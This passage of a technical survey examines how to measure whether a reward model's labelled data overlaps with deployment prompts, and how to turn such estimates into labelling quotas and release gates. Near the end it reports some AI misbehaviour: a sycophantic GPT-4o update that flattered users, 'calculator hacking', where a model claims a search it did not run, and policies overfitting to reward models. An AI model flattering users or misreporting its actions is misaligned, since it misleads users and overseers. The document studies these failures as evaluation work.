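*Characterization of Overlap in Observational Studies* (Oberst, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) presents a method for describing in words where two groups overlap. A product team could use this description to learn which prompts the reward model has seen, which it can't work out from an effective sample size of 6,800. The method was developed for medical and social data, where two groups receive different treatments and researchers can compare outcomes only for the kinds of people found in both. For reward learning, the two groups are the labelled and the deployment inputs.

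An input is in their overlap region if it lies in the smallest region containing a share α of all the data and each group has a probability above ε at that point. The first condition is needed because a classifier must score every input, and an input far from both groups can easily get 0.5. In a test on iris flower measurements, a method without the first condition placed several flowers of an unobserved third species in the overlap between two others.

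Their algorithm, OverRule, works in three stages:

1. Scatter artificial points evenly over the space of possible inputs, and find short rules that include at least a share α of the real data but as few artificial points as possible.
2. Train a classifier to predict which group each real input belongs to, and mark those where every group's probability is above ε.
3. Find short rules that reproduce these marks within the region from the first stage.

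Oberst and colleagues mention ε = 0.1 as a rule of thumb and got the best results for revealing excluded regions with α at 0.98 or higher. With samples of equal size, ε = 0.1 allows density ratios between 1/9 and 9, so health prompts, with a ratio of 3, pass. A reward model doesn't need the lower limit, because prompts that are common in the labelled data and rare in deployment cause no harm. Oberst and colleagues also describe a one-sided version for evaluating treatment policies, which requires past examples only of the treatments that the policy would choose. With α at 0.98, the rules may leave out a topic that makes up 1% of both samples, even if the developer has plenty of labels for it.

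In a study of job training, the true overlap region was known from a randomised trial. A logistic regression identified it with 96% balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy inside and outside the region. OverRule's description of that classifier used 21 conditions and reached 88%, while an older method that describes the region as a single box reached 80%. The rules also revealed gaps in the data. For example, it included no one with a high income but no degree.

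In a second study, of opioid prescriptions after surgery, the rules covered 27% of patients and matched the underlying classifier with 90% balanced accuracy. Two surgeons and a medical student found the rules easy to interpret. They had more trouble with a version that described the patients outside the region, because it contained many double negatives.

The rules have to use properties that people understand, so they can't be conditions on individual numbers in an embedding. The developer can tag each prompt with its topic, language and length, use a classifier trained on the embedding to mark which prompts have overlap, and then use OverRule to describe the marked prompts in terms of the tags. Oberst and colleagues leave open how well the method works on inputs with many dimensions, which is a reason to keep the number of tags small. The tags also limit what the rules can describe. If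 legal questions are tagged "writing", no rule can exclude them without excluding other writing requests, so the developer should read the marked prompts and add any missing tags before fitting the rules.

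## Whether measured overlap predicts reward-model error

A density ratio or nearest-neighbour distance is useful only if the reward model makes more mistakes where the estimate shows poor overlap. When the estimate is computed from an embedding, this can fail because the embedding is only a proxy for the features that determine the reward. The embedding can include irrelevant detail that makes well-covered prompts look new, or omit a relevant feature and so hide how new prompts differ from the training data. Theory explains both errors, but few experiments have measured how often they occur in reward models.

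### Irrelevant detail that hides overlap

*Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) analyses studies that compare treated people with untreated ones. Researchers like to adjust for many characteristics to make it less likely that an unrecorded difference explains the result. But the more characteristics they include, the better these predict who received the treatment. The same problem arises when a developer uses a large embedding to compare deployment inputs with labelled ones.

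The analysis starts from an assumption called strict overlap. As before, s(x) is the probability that an input x came from the deployment sample. For some constant η between 0 and 0.5, every input must satisfy

η ≤ s(x) ≤ 1 − η.

If the samples are equally large and η = 0.1, all density ratios lie between 1/9 and 9. D'Amour and colleagues prove that strict overlap limits the distance between the average vectors of the two samples:

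‖μ_dep − μ_lab‖ ≤ √( v × ( 1/(η(1 − η)) − 4 ) ),

where v is the largest variance in any direction, taken from the sample in which it is smaller. If the embedding has p independent dimensions with a variance of 1, the limit at η = 0.1 is 2.67 for any p. The average difference per dimension is therefore at most 2.67/√p, which is 0.27 standard deviations for 100 dimensions and 0.04 for 4,096.

Suppose deployment prompts differ from labelled ones by 0.05 standard deviations in each of 4,096 independent, normally distributed dimensions. A classifier that uses one dimension tells the two apart correctly 51% of the time, while the best classifier that uses all of them does so 94.5% of the time. Strict overlap with η = 0.1 would cap accuracy at 90%, so the assumption fails even though no single dimension differs noticeably. More comparisons from the same source would not help, because the theorem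 is about the distributions, not the sample size.

A reward model needs only the upper limit on the density ratio, but dropping the lower limit makes little difference to the result. If ratios can range from 0 to 9, the limit on the distance rises from 2.67 to 2.83.

The theorem is less restrictive when the embedding dimensions are strongly correlated. If the variance of 4,096 dimensions is spread evenly over 20 directions, v is about 205, and the average difference per dimension can be as large as 0.6. A developer can calculate v before deciding how much weight to give a high classifier accuracy.

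Strict overlap can also hold in a large embedding if the samples differ only through a simple summary of the inputs. In the three-category example, suppose that the prompts within each category (health, coding and writing) have the same mixture of questions and styles in deployment as at labelling. Every health prompt then has a density ratio of 3, however many dimensions the embedding has. Strict overlap is harder to satisfy when the samples also have many small differences in wording, formatting and style within the categories.

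Statisticians often respond to poor overlap by trimming, which means dropping the cases with extreme probabilities. D'Amour and colleagues show that trimming can remove most of the data. If the best classifier is right 99% of the time, at most 10% of inputs can have a probability between 0.1 and 0.9. A developer who trusted the reward model only on those inputs would reject at least 90% of the combined data, possibly because of differences in formatting. When this happens, D'Amour and colleagues suggest methods that remove information from the covariates instead of dropping cases.

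### Keeping only what predicts the outcome

Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, develop a method of this kind. One of their examples is how an email's politeness affects how quickly the recipient replies. The topic may affect both the tone and the reply time, so a fair comparison has to adjust for it. Adjusting for the whole text should account for the topic, but the text also determines the tone. Given the full text, the probability that an email is polite is either 0 or 1, so overlap fails completely. The violation is only apparent, because the adjustment doesn't need the words that only express politeness.

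Their method has four steps:

1. Train a language model to make two predictions of the reply time from the text, one for a polite email and one for a rude email.
2. Represent each email by only these two numbers.
3. Estimate the probability that an email is polite from the two numbers.
4. Combine the predictions and this probability in a standard estimator of the effect.

Gui and Veitch prove that the two numbers are sufficient under three assumptions: the text contains every common cause of the tone and the outcome, readers perceive the tone that the writer intended, and overlap holds once the part of the text affected only by tone is removed. They say that the results of D'Amour and colleagues don't directly apply, because Gui and Veitch assume that a low-dimensional summary can account for the confounding. They also train the network to predict the tone, because training might otherwise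 discard information that the adjustment needs. The estimator never uses that prediction.

A developer could apply the same idea by comparing labelled and deployment inputs only on the features that predict preferences. The product's standing instructions would then affect the comparison only if they changed which answer people preferred.

However, Gui and Veitch have outcomes for both polite and rude emails, while the developer has outcomes only for the labelled sample. If a feature affects preferences only on legal questions, and the training comparisons contain none, keeping that feature does not improve the model's fit to the training data. Gui and Veitch note that their method can reveal a failure of overlap if both predictions are accurate. In reward learning, predictions are likely to be least accurate on the inputs that the check is meant to find.

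### Discarded features that create false overlap

Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, examine what happens when a representation discards too much. They study methods that learn from labelled data in one setting and unlabelled data in another. Many of these methods choose a representation by minimising

error on the labelled data + α × distance between the two samples,

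where α is a constant and the distance compares the samples after the network has transformed them. The hope is that a model that works on one sample will work on the other if the two look alike.

They give an example in which both terms are zero and every prediction in the new setting is wrong. In a reward-learning version, the two features are length and truthfulness, and people always prefer the truthful answer. In the labelled comparisons, all truthful answers are long and all false ones are short, but in deployment all truthful answers are short and all false ones are long. Half the answers in each sample are long, and half are truthful.

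| Features the embedding keeps | Overlap between samples | Lowest error on labelled comparisons | Deployment error of that model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length and truthfulness | None | 0% | Anything from 0% to 100% |
| Truthfulness | Complete | 0% | 0% |
| Length | Complete | 0% | 100% |

A developer without deployment labels can't tell the second row from the third, because in both a classifier can't separate the samples, the effective sample size equals the number of comparisons, and the reward model fits every label. The problem is visible only in the embedding with both features.

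Johansson and colleagues explain the failure with an existing bound:

deployment error ≤ labelled error + distance + λ.

The distance measures how much the rate at which two models disagree can differ between the two samples, and λ is the lowest sum of errors on both samples that any single model can achieve. Compressing the inputs can reduce the distance but never λ. In the length-only embedding, the labelled error and the distance are both 0 and λ is 1, because any rule based on length is wrong on one of the two samples. The bound therefore allows a deployment error of 100%, but the developer can't see this because calculating λ requires deployment labels.

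Discarding a feature can also make prompt shift look like preference shift. Suppose an embedding gives legal questions the same vectors as writing requests. People prefer the more vivid answer 80% of the time for writing requests but only 10% of the time for legal questions. If legal questions go from none of the prompts with these vectors to a quarter of them, the rate at which people prefer the vivid answer falls from 80% to 62.5%. Nobody's preferences have changed, but the same vectors now represent a different mix of prompts.

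A small distance between the samples doesn't guarantee overlap, even if the embedding keeps the right features. Johansson and colleagues construct two problems in which MMD is smaller for the one with missing support. The same can happen in the three-category example. Its original shift has an MMD² of 0.08, and the comparisons cover every category. If instead 5% of the prompts change from coding to legal questions and nothing else changes, MMD² is only 0.005, but the comparisons contain no legal questions.

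They propose a measure based on support. An input counts as poorly supported if its labelled density is below a chosen threshold and no higher than its deployment density. The measure is the share of such inputs in deployment minus their share in the labelled data. With a threshold of 0.05, it is 0 for the original shift and 0.05 for the shift to legal questions. The measure ranks the two shifts correctly, but only if the embedding separates legal questions from the other categories.

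Making the samples look alike is sometimes harmless. *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (2022) defines a class of shifts in which one part of the data has a stable relationship with the label, and establishes when each family of methods can and can't learn that part. A developer who relies on such a method has to assume that the shift is one under which it works.

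Compression can hide a difference between the samples but can't create one. If an embedding merges writing and health prompts, their ratios of 1 and 3 become a single ratio of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Good overlap in a detailed embedding is therefore reassuring if the embedding contains the features that matter. A gap in a coarse embedding reflects a real difference between the texts, though people may not care about it. A gap that appears in a detailed embedding but disappears in a coarse one is harder to interpret, because the missing detail may be formatting or truthfulness. The developer needs deployment labels to find out which.

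### Early evidence on calibration and detection

LeVine and colleagues' translation experiment offers some early evidence, because they measured calibration and tried to detect the shift as well as measuring accuracy. When a well-calibrated reward model gives its chosen answer an 80% chance of being preferred, it is right about 80% of the time. To compute calibration error, they sorted predictions into ten groups by confidence and averaged the difference between each group's confidence and accuracy.

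To detect unfamiliar inputs, they adapted a quantity called the energy score:

E = −log( e^r(x, A) + e^r(x, B) ).

The method uses high energy, which means that both responses have low scores, as a sign that the input is unlike the training data. The last column of the table gives the probability that the method ranks a random shifted input as more unusual than a random original one. Guessing would give 50%.

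| Translated text | Accuracy lost (points) | Calibration error (%) | Detection (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 14.5 | – |
| Prompts | 2.0 | 10.8 | 63.1 |
| Responses | 6.6 | 20.0 | 72.8 |
| Both | 7.9 | 19.8 | 77.1 |

The shifts that were easier to detect also caused larger losses of accuracy, as they should if detection is a useful warning signal. But this result compares only three groups of inputs for one reward model, and it doesn't show that the more unusual inputs within a group had more errors. Detection was also too weak to sort individual inputs. A threshold that correctly classified 95% of one kind of input misclassified 60% to 72% of the other kind.

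The energy score also depends on a constant for each prompt that comparisons don't determine, since adding 5 to the scores of both responses lowers the energy by 5. If the energy score detects unfamiliar inputs, it relies partly on reward levels that the labels don't determine. LeVine and colleagues chose a method that needs only the model's outputs, and left out distances to the training set because developers don't always release that data. Their results therefore don't test whether distance in an embedding predicts error.

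When LeVine and colleagues randomly changed a few words in the responses, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the reward model became overconfident. When they changed most of the words, confidence fell too, and calibration became better than on the original responses. A model that is unsure and often wrong can be well calibrated, so good calibration on such texts isn't reassuring. They warn that the original labels may no longer apply to heavily altered texts and that random word changes don't represent any real shift. If overconfidence after small changes also occurs with real prompts, the most dangerous inputs may be those fairly close to the training data.

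### Transfer between preference datasets

Le and colleagues provide newer evidence with larger models. Besides the models that learned from a weaker model's labels, they trained eight-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen reward models on each dataset's own labels and tested them on other datasets of the same type. The helpfulness datasets were HelpSteer3, UltraFeedback and Anthropic Helpful, and the harmlessness datasets were Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL.

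The table, calculated from their accuracy figures, shows how many points a model loses on a test dataset when it is trained on a different dataset instead of the test dataset's own labels. Each figure averages the two model families.

| Datasets | Train on first, test on second | Train on second, test on first |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3, Anthropic Helpful | 12.3 | 12.7 |
| HelpSteer3, UltraFeedback | 4.7 | 8.8 |
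| Anthropic Helpful, UltraFeedback | 4.0 | 8.1 |
| Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF | −4.3 | 7.9 |
| Anthropic Harmless, RAIL | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, RAIL | 10.2 | −7.2 |

The average loss is 5.2 points. Training on a weaker model's labels adds between 0.2 and 2.8 points to this loss on average, depending on the method, so most of the loss occurs even with the original labels.

In the last row, models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF lose 10.2 points on RAIL, while models trained on RAIL beat them by 7.2 points on PKU-SafeRLHF's own test set. Symmetric distances such as total variation and MMD can't predict this difference because they have the same value in both directions. Chi-squared distance depends on the direction, but it is never negative, and no overlap estimate would predict that training on other data improves accuracy. The amount of data doesn't explain the result, since RAIL has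 less than a third as many training comparisons as PKU-SafeRLHF. Cleaner labels or clearer differences between responses in RAIL might explain it.

Difference in response length, a simple measure of distance between datasets, is not shown to predict transfer here. Over all six pairs, the rank correlation between the ratio of average preferred-response lengths and the average loss is c = 0.37, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with only six pairs. Length could seem predictive from HelpSteer3 and Anthropic Helpful alone, because their preferred responses average 389 and 56 tokens and transfer between them causes the largest average loss.

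Le and colleagues also measured how training changes a network's internal representations. They used two standard similarity measures, CKA and CCA, to compare each trained reward model with the original network on the same texts. This comparison doesn't measure whether the training and test texts overlap, so a small change in the representations is not evidence of good coverage.

Keeping representations close to those of the original network didn't guarantee accuracy either. The ANCHOR method adds a penalty for moving the representations of response tokens away from their original positions. A Llama model trained on HelpSteer3 with a weaker model's labels scored 54.4% on Anthropic Helpful without the penalty, 61.2% with a weak penalty and 58.2% with a strong one. The strong penalty kept the representations closer to their original positions than the weak one did, but the resulting model was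 less accurate on all three helpfulness datasets.

Another of their measurements comes closer to testing for discarded features. They froze the representations of models trained on HelpSteer3, fitted a linear model to HelpSteer3's labels, and tested it on the other datasets. On Anthropic Helpful, the linear model transferred better with ANCHOR's representations, scoring 60.0%, than with those from ordinary training on the weaker model's labels, where it scored 55.1%. The remaining error could come from missing features or from a poorly fitted rule, and this test can't distinguish between them. Fitting one linear model to labels from both datasets would help, because high error on either would suggest that the representation can't support a single rule for both. It would also give a practical estimate of λ in the bound that Johansson and colleagues use.

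Le and colleagues describe the difference between these datasets as a compound shift and don't claim that changes in representation alone caused the errors. Their results can't show how much of the loss one could have predicted from an estimate of prompt overlap.

### Different rewards from the same embedding

Overlap estimates describe the inputs, but a reward model's errors also depend on which pairs it was trained on and how often each kind occurred. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with reward models that score descriptions of images. Each model applies linear weights to the features of a frozen network and is trained to prefer a real caption to an altered version, such as one that changes a red fence to blue.

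They divided the altered captions according to whether CLIP, a model that matches images with text, could detect the change, and trained one reward model on each half. The two models had similar accuracy on a general benchmark but differed by 6.4 points in judging which captions described things that weren't in the image. Both models used the same embedding, so the difference came from the training pairs.

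With a fixed penalty on large weights, the best weights depend on an average of the feature differences between real and altered captions, where each difference counts in proportion to the probability that the reward model still ranks that pair wrongly. Changing how often each kind of difference occurs therefore changes the weights, even if every kind still occurs. If the true reward were exactly linear in the features and there were no penalty, these proportions would affect only how precisely the data determine the weights. When the features are incomplete, the proportions can also change which reward the model learns. The model can then learn different rewards from two datasets that cover the same directions, so support is not enough to predict the error.

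### Distance from the average and disagreement between models

Sahoo and colleagues report the opposite of what a developer would expect from a distance measure. They trained three versions of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen policy with DPO, each with a different value of β, which controls how strongly training keeps the policy near its starting point. They then trained each version further on maths problems, using the average score of three small reward models trained on resampled UltraFeedback comparisons.

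As β rose from 0.31 to 2.38, the average distance between the policy's responses and the centre of the reward models' training data fell from about 0.175 to 0.163, while the standard deviation between the three reward models' scores rose from 1.80 to 2.09. If disagreement indicates error, the reward models' scores were least reliable for the responses closest to the training data.

Three values of β are too few to establish a relationship. Sahoo and colleagues report perfect rank correlations and treat them as statistically significant, but three values can be ordered in only six ways, so an unrelated measure has a one in three chance of a perfect correlation, positive or negative. According to their algorithm, they also measured distance before the final stage of training and disagreement during it, so the two measurements don't cover the same responses.

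Like the Mahalanobis distance, their measure relies on a single centre, so a maths answer may be close to that centre even if the reward models were trained on few similar answers. Measuring the distances to individual nearby training texts could give a different result.

Disagreement between reward models is also an imperfect measure of error. Three models can agree on a wrong answer, especially if they learned from the same biased labels. They can also agree about every preference and still give different raw scores, because adding a constant to all of a model's scores for a prompt doesn't change its preferences. Sahoo and colleagues calculated disagreement from raw scores, so some of it may have no effect on how the models rank responses. Measuring disagreement about the difference in score between two responses to the same prompt would avoid this problem.

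The paper also describes its finding inconsistently. One passage reports that responses from high-β policies were closer to the training data, but the conclusion attributes those policies' failures to responses outside it. The result is a reason not to assume that closeness to an average means reliability, but it can't show that closeness causes errors.

### A direct test of the estimates

Direct tests appear to be rare. None of these experiments tests how well a prompt's embedding distance or density ratio predicts whether the reward model ranks its responses correctly. In the UltraFeedback correlation experiment, accuracy falls as overlap in known features gets worse, but Kobalczyk and van der Schaar did not estimate that overlap from an embedding.

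Researchers could begin with the datasets that Le and colleagues used. For each test comparison, they would calculate its distance from the training data, its density ratio and the uncertainty u(z), then check whether the reward model made more mistakes where these values were high. This would be cheap, but different annotation rules could still produce the errors. A more decisive experiment would control the overlap:

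1. Collect comparisons on many topics from the same group of annotators under the same instructions, with several labels for each comparison. Record the topic and the main features of both responses.
2. Set aside a test set, then create several training sets by removing known parts of the remaining data. For example, one could have no health prompts, another could have a tenth of them, and a third could lack comparisons between short truthful answers and long false ones.
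3. Train several reward models on each reduced set and several on an equally large random sample of the full data.
4. Calculate the overlap estimates for every test comparison in several embeddings before looking at its labels.
5. Check whether the estimates predict how much more often the models trained on reduced data disagree with the annotators than the models trained on the random sample do.

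The models trained on the random sample are needed because some comparisons are hard no matter how many similar ones the training data contain. If annotators split 60 to 40, no reward model can agree with more than 60% of their labels on average. A distance measure that assigned large distances to such comparisons would seem to predict error, even if missing data did not cause the error.

The experiment should test both ways an embedding can mislead. Researchers could add the same irrelevant instructions to every test prompt, and a reliable procedure would predict the same error as before. They could also use an embedding that gives two topics the same vectors even though people judge their answers differently. A reliable procedure would still reveal the missing topic, perhaps by comparing several embeddings.

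To be useful, overlap estimates must also predict errors that the reward model's own confidence does not. If the scores of two responses differ by 0.2, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that the higher-scoring one will lose 45% of the time. The overlap estimate adds information if, among comparisons with similar score differences, the reward model makes more errors on those with poor overlap. LeVine and colleagues found overconfidence after small changes to responses, which suggests that this could happen.

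Such a test needs many comparisons. If accuracy were 70% on the fifth of test comparisons with the best overlap and 65% on the fifth with the worst, researchers would need about 1,400 comparisons in each fifth, or 7,000 in total, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The HelpSteer3 test set used by Le and colleagues has 915 comparisons, so each fifth would contain 183. The difference would then have to be about 14 percentage points for researchers to have the same chance of detecting it.

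The labels should come from comparisons between responses that a deployed policy might produce. A benchmark score isn't a safe replacement for these comparisons. When Li and colleagues retrained their image-caption reward model on a policy's own errors, choosing captions with the retrained model reduced hallucinations, but the model's scores on the reward benchmarks fell.

If distances in a general embedding predict the extra errors within each topic, developers can use deployment logs to find many of the prompts on which the reward model is unreliable. If only overlap in the recorded features predicts these errors, someone has to identify the features that affect preferences before measuring coverage. If adding the estimates to the difference in scores doesn't improve the predictions, the embedding check isn't worth running for this purpose.

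## Turning shift sets and overlap estimates into rules for a training pipeline

A developer who measures an effective sample size of 6,800 still has to decide whether to buy labels, retrain the reward model or delay a release. In principle, the threshold for acting follows from two costs. If acting needlessly costs F and failing to act on a serious reward-model error costs M, the developer should act when the probability of such an error exceeds

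F / (F + M).

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act once the probability of error reaches 1/21, or about 5%. But applying this rule requires a curve that converts an overlap estimate into a probability of error, and the experiments on whether overlap predicts error don't provide one, so the thresholds below are matters of judgement for now.

| Rule | Input | Example threshold | False alarm | Miss |
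|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling quota | Deployment share and number of comparisons for each prompt group | 500 comparisons for any group with at least 1% of prompts | Labels that improve nothing | A group whose answers nobody has judged |
| Clipped reweighting | Density ratio of each comparison | No weight above 10 | Less precise training | Training that still follows the old mix of prompts |
| Release gate | Effective sample size | Two-thirds of the number of comparisons | A sound model held back | A policy trained on wrong scores |
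| Human review | Distance of each input from the labelled data | Further out than 95% of held-out labelled inputs | Reviewers' time | A wrong score used in training |
| Drift trigger | Regular samples of deployment prompts | Total variation of 0.1 since labelling | A labelling round and a new reward model | An outdated reward model |

### Labelling quotas

The right quota depends on which error the developer wants to reduce. Suppose 10,000 comparisons must cover deployment prompts that are 39% coding, 30% writing, 30% health and 1% legal. Suppose also that the reward model learns each group separately and that its squared error in a group is inversely proportional to the number of comparisons there. To estimate the average reward over all prompts most precisely, the developer would buy comparisons in proportion to deployment share, including 100 legal ones, because errors from different groups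 partly cancel in that average. To minimise the average squared error across prompts, the developer would buy in proportion to the square root of the share, including about 550 legal comparisons. To minimise the error in the worst group, the developer would buy 2,500 comparisons for each group.

A quota of 500 is close to what the typical-prompt objective requires. It's also enough for a rough test, because an accuracy of 70% measured on 500 held-out comparisons has a margin of error of about 4 points.

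Tang and colleagues derive a budget rule for sampling responses from the policy. If processing a prompt takes c_prefill units of compute and generating one response takes c_decode, their bound implies sampling (c_prefill / c_decode)^(2/3) responses per prompt, with a minimum of one. When processing the prompt takes eight times as much compute as generating a response, the rule gives four responses per prompt. They say that more relevant labels can improve the reward model's fit and that labels closer to the policy's own responses can reduce the mismatch, but they acknowledge deriving no rule for how many preference labels to collect.

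*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the quotas Meta used in production while improving the models behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The company first removed near-duplicate prompts from user traffic using an embedding. It then required at least 10% of the sampled conversations to be at their first turn and allowed no character to supply more than 3%. It also adjusted the sample by language, region, user's purpose and conversation length to match either actual traffic or a chosen target. Annotators judged responses in the selected conversations.

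The stated reasons for the two limits are that first impressions matter and that popular characters would otherwise dominate. These reasons make sense for the product, but they don't show that 10% is enough for an accurate reward model. Because the limits are shares of a sample, 10% may also be very few comparisons if the sample is small.

A quota on prompts doesn't guarantee the latent overlap that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar require. For example, all 500 legal comparisons could be between two long answers. Nie and colleagues filter out pairs that differ too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model doesn't learn to favour these superficial features. But the remaining pairs contain less information about how much people value length when they do care about it.

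### Clipped reweighting

Reweighting changes the training mix without new labels by multiplying each comparison's loss by its capped density ratio. The cap is the threshold, and setting it too low can do more harm than good.

The uneven reward model has losses of 0.3 on coding, 0.5 on writing and 0.9 on health, for an average deployment loss of 0.54. Capping the health weight at 2 instead of 3 lowers the estimate to 0.50, an error of 0.04. The cap also raises the effective sample size from 6,800 to 8,400, but if individual losses have a standard deviation of 0.6, this reduces the standard error only from 0.0073 to 0.0066. A cap of 2 would be worthwhile only with fewer than about 60 comparisons. Caps make more sense for estimated ratios in the hundreds or thousands, where the classifier is least reliable.

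If the classifier distinguishes the data by formatting rather than topic, reweighting reduces precision for no benefit. Health questions stay underrepresented if the cap is too low, and legal questions stay missing whatever the cap is.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* proposes reweighting towards the current policy's responses. Retraining the reward model after every policy update would take too much compute, so the method retrains it after a fixed number of updates. It outperformed standard PPO and DPO in tests on summarisation and chatbot tasks. The paper argues that missing support is not a problem for responses, because a language model gives every possible response a non-zero probability. This is formally true, but a response with a probability of one in a trillion almost certainly won't appear among 10,000 comparisons. Prompts lack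 even the formal guarantee, because the source they are drawn from may give some of them zero probability.

Other proposals change the reward model during policy training. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) adapts it to the latest policy's responses and reports faster training and better results on a separate test set. The method tries to make the reward model insensitive to the difference between old and new responses, so it may discard a feature that matters, as Johansson and colleagues warn. In *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026), the reward model's own scores determine which new responses count as good or bad examples for its next update. This can make its scores more consistent, but it provides no evidence of what people prefer on topics they have never judged.

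### A release gate that conflicts with the quota

Suppose that before release the developer requires an effective sample size of at least two-thirds of the number of comparisons, and 500 comparisons for each group that makes up at least 1% of deployment prompts. The table applies both rules to three possible datasets, with the effective sample size calculated in the usual way from the weights of the labelled inputs.

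| Coding | Writing | Health | Legal | Effective sample size ÷ comparisons | Gate | Quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 67.4% | Pass | Fail |
| 6,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 65.4% | Fail | Pass |
| 3,900 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 100 | 100% | Pass | Fail |

With the original data, the release passes the gate even though nobody has judged a legal answer. The quota requires 500 legal comparisons, but once the developer buys them, the release fails the gate. Legal questions now make up 4.8% of the comparisons but only 1% of deployment, so each legal comparison gets a weight of 0.21 and adds little to the effective sample size. In the last row, the comparisons match deployment exactly and get a perfect score, but 100 legal comparisons are too few to meet the quota.

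The new labels raised the effective sample size from 6,743 to 6,870, and only its ratio to the number of comparisons fell. A gate should therefore use a fixed minimum, such as 6,000, so that buying labels for a neglected group can't cause a failure. A fixed minimum would still not detect that legal labels are missing. The effective sample size calculated from the deployment inputs, 4,092, would fail both the ratio gate and the fixed minimum, but it depends on a well-calibrated classifier. The quota is a more reliable check for missing groups, provided someone has named them.

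A gate can also block a release even when the reward model is accurate. For example, Meta removes near-duplicates, which makes common prompts rarer in the labelled data than in traffic. This lowers the effective sample size, although the duplicates may have added little information.

### What laboratories check before release

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company's checks failed to stop a harmful update to GPT-4o. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. Offline evaluations had generally looked good, and users in small-scale tests liked the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy. It completed the launch on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing the update three days later.

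An overlap gate would probably have let this update through. One of the changes was a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings come from real ChatGPT conversations, so the signal covered deployment prompts well, but it could favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI later committed to blocking launches over problems such as hallucination, deception and personality, even if the evidence is qualitative and the test metrics look good.

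OpenAI has since tested unreleased models on sampled production prompts. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took conversations with an earlier model, generated the next response with a new model, and used another model to look for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. Where the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for a set of deliberately difficult prompts.

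Predicting the rate itself was harder. For GPT-5.4, the method was no more accurate overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. Its largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test environment and the real product. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Changes in the conversations therefore mattered less than the test environment, although the study covered successive versions of one product and not a launch for a new audience.

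Williams and colleagues write that the estimates can inform the decision to release a model, which is weaker than a rule that blocks a release when the estimated rate exceeds a threshold. The estimates also measure the policy's behaviour, not the reward model's accuracy. But OpenAI suggests that the technique could simulate any property of a deployed model, and developers could adapt it to test reward models. They would sample production prompts, generate two responses to each with the release candidate, and ask annotators which is better. About 900 comparisons would measure an accuracy of 70% to within 3 points. This costs more than calculating an effective sample size, but it measures the reward model's error directly.

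At Meta, Nie and colleagues measure how often the reward model prefers a new chat model's responses to those of its predecessor, using both user prompts and prompts from internal testing. For version 12, this win rate was 70.7% on user prompts but only 43.7% on internal ones. In a live test, version 12 left the breadth of engagement almost unchanged and reduced its depth by 2.9%, whereas the previous version had improved breadth by 4.5% and depth by 18.2%. The team concluded that the policy had overfitted to the reward model. It now keeps win rates below 65%, aims for 60%, and treats a large difference between the win rates on the two prompt sets as a warning.

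The two prompt sets work like a small shift set with two named groups. Requiring a win rate above 50% in both would have stopped version 12. There is less evidence for the 65% limit. The team chose it after one failure, and the next three versions stayed below it and did well, so nobody knows how many good versions it would block. The limit also protects user engagement, which a model can increase through the kind of flattery that OpenAI had to withdraw.

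### Human review of poorly covered inputs

Developers mainly use reward models during training, so abstention usually means withholding a score or leaving a prompt out of policy training, and the user still gets an answer. Leike and colleagues suggested passing unfamiliar inputs to a person, but a simple distance threshold would send reviewers mostly familiar inputs.

In the earlier example, where the threshold flags all legal questions and 5% of other prompts, only about one in six flagged prompts is legal. Suppose the reward model ranks responses wrongly on half of the legal prompts and 30% of the others, whether flagged or not. Reviewers would then find an error in 33% of flagged prompts, barely more than the 30% they would find by choosing prompts at random. A stricter threshold that still flags all legal prompts but only 1% of the others would cut the number of prompts to review by two-thirds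 and raise the share with errors to 40%.

Sorting the flagged prompts by topic and labeling 500 comparisons from the legal group costs less than reviewing prompts individually, which makes sense mainly when one wrong score would have serious consequences. Leaving flagged prompts out of training could make the policy learn less from people who write in an unusual dialect or style, because their prompts may be flagged more often. The policy will also have to answer legal questions after release, whether or not it trained on them.

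Nie and colleagues describe a related practice at Meta, where people review AI characters manually when automated safety checks are uncertain. A possible safety violation triggers this review, rather than a lack of similar comparisons.

For policy training, the same team selects user prompts on which the policy's responses get low or widely varying reward scores, to correct the policy's weaknesses. This is nearly the opposite of abstention. But scores can also be low because the reward model's training data covers the topic poorly, in which case this selection sends more poorly covered prompts into training. Comparisons don't determine whether one prompt's scores should be lower than another's, so variation between responses to the same prompt is the safer criterion.

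### New labels when prompts drift

A drift trigger starts a round of labelling when deployment prompts have moved far enough from the labelled ones. If a product changes as much as ChatGPT's mix of work and non-work messages did between June 2024 and June 2025, total variation grows by 0.20 a year. At a steady pace, a threshold of 0.10 would trigger two rounds a year, and a threshold of 0.05 four.

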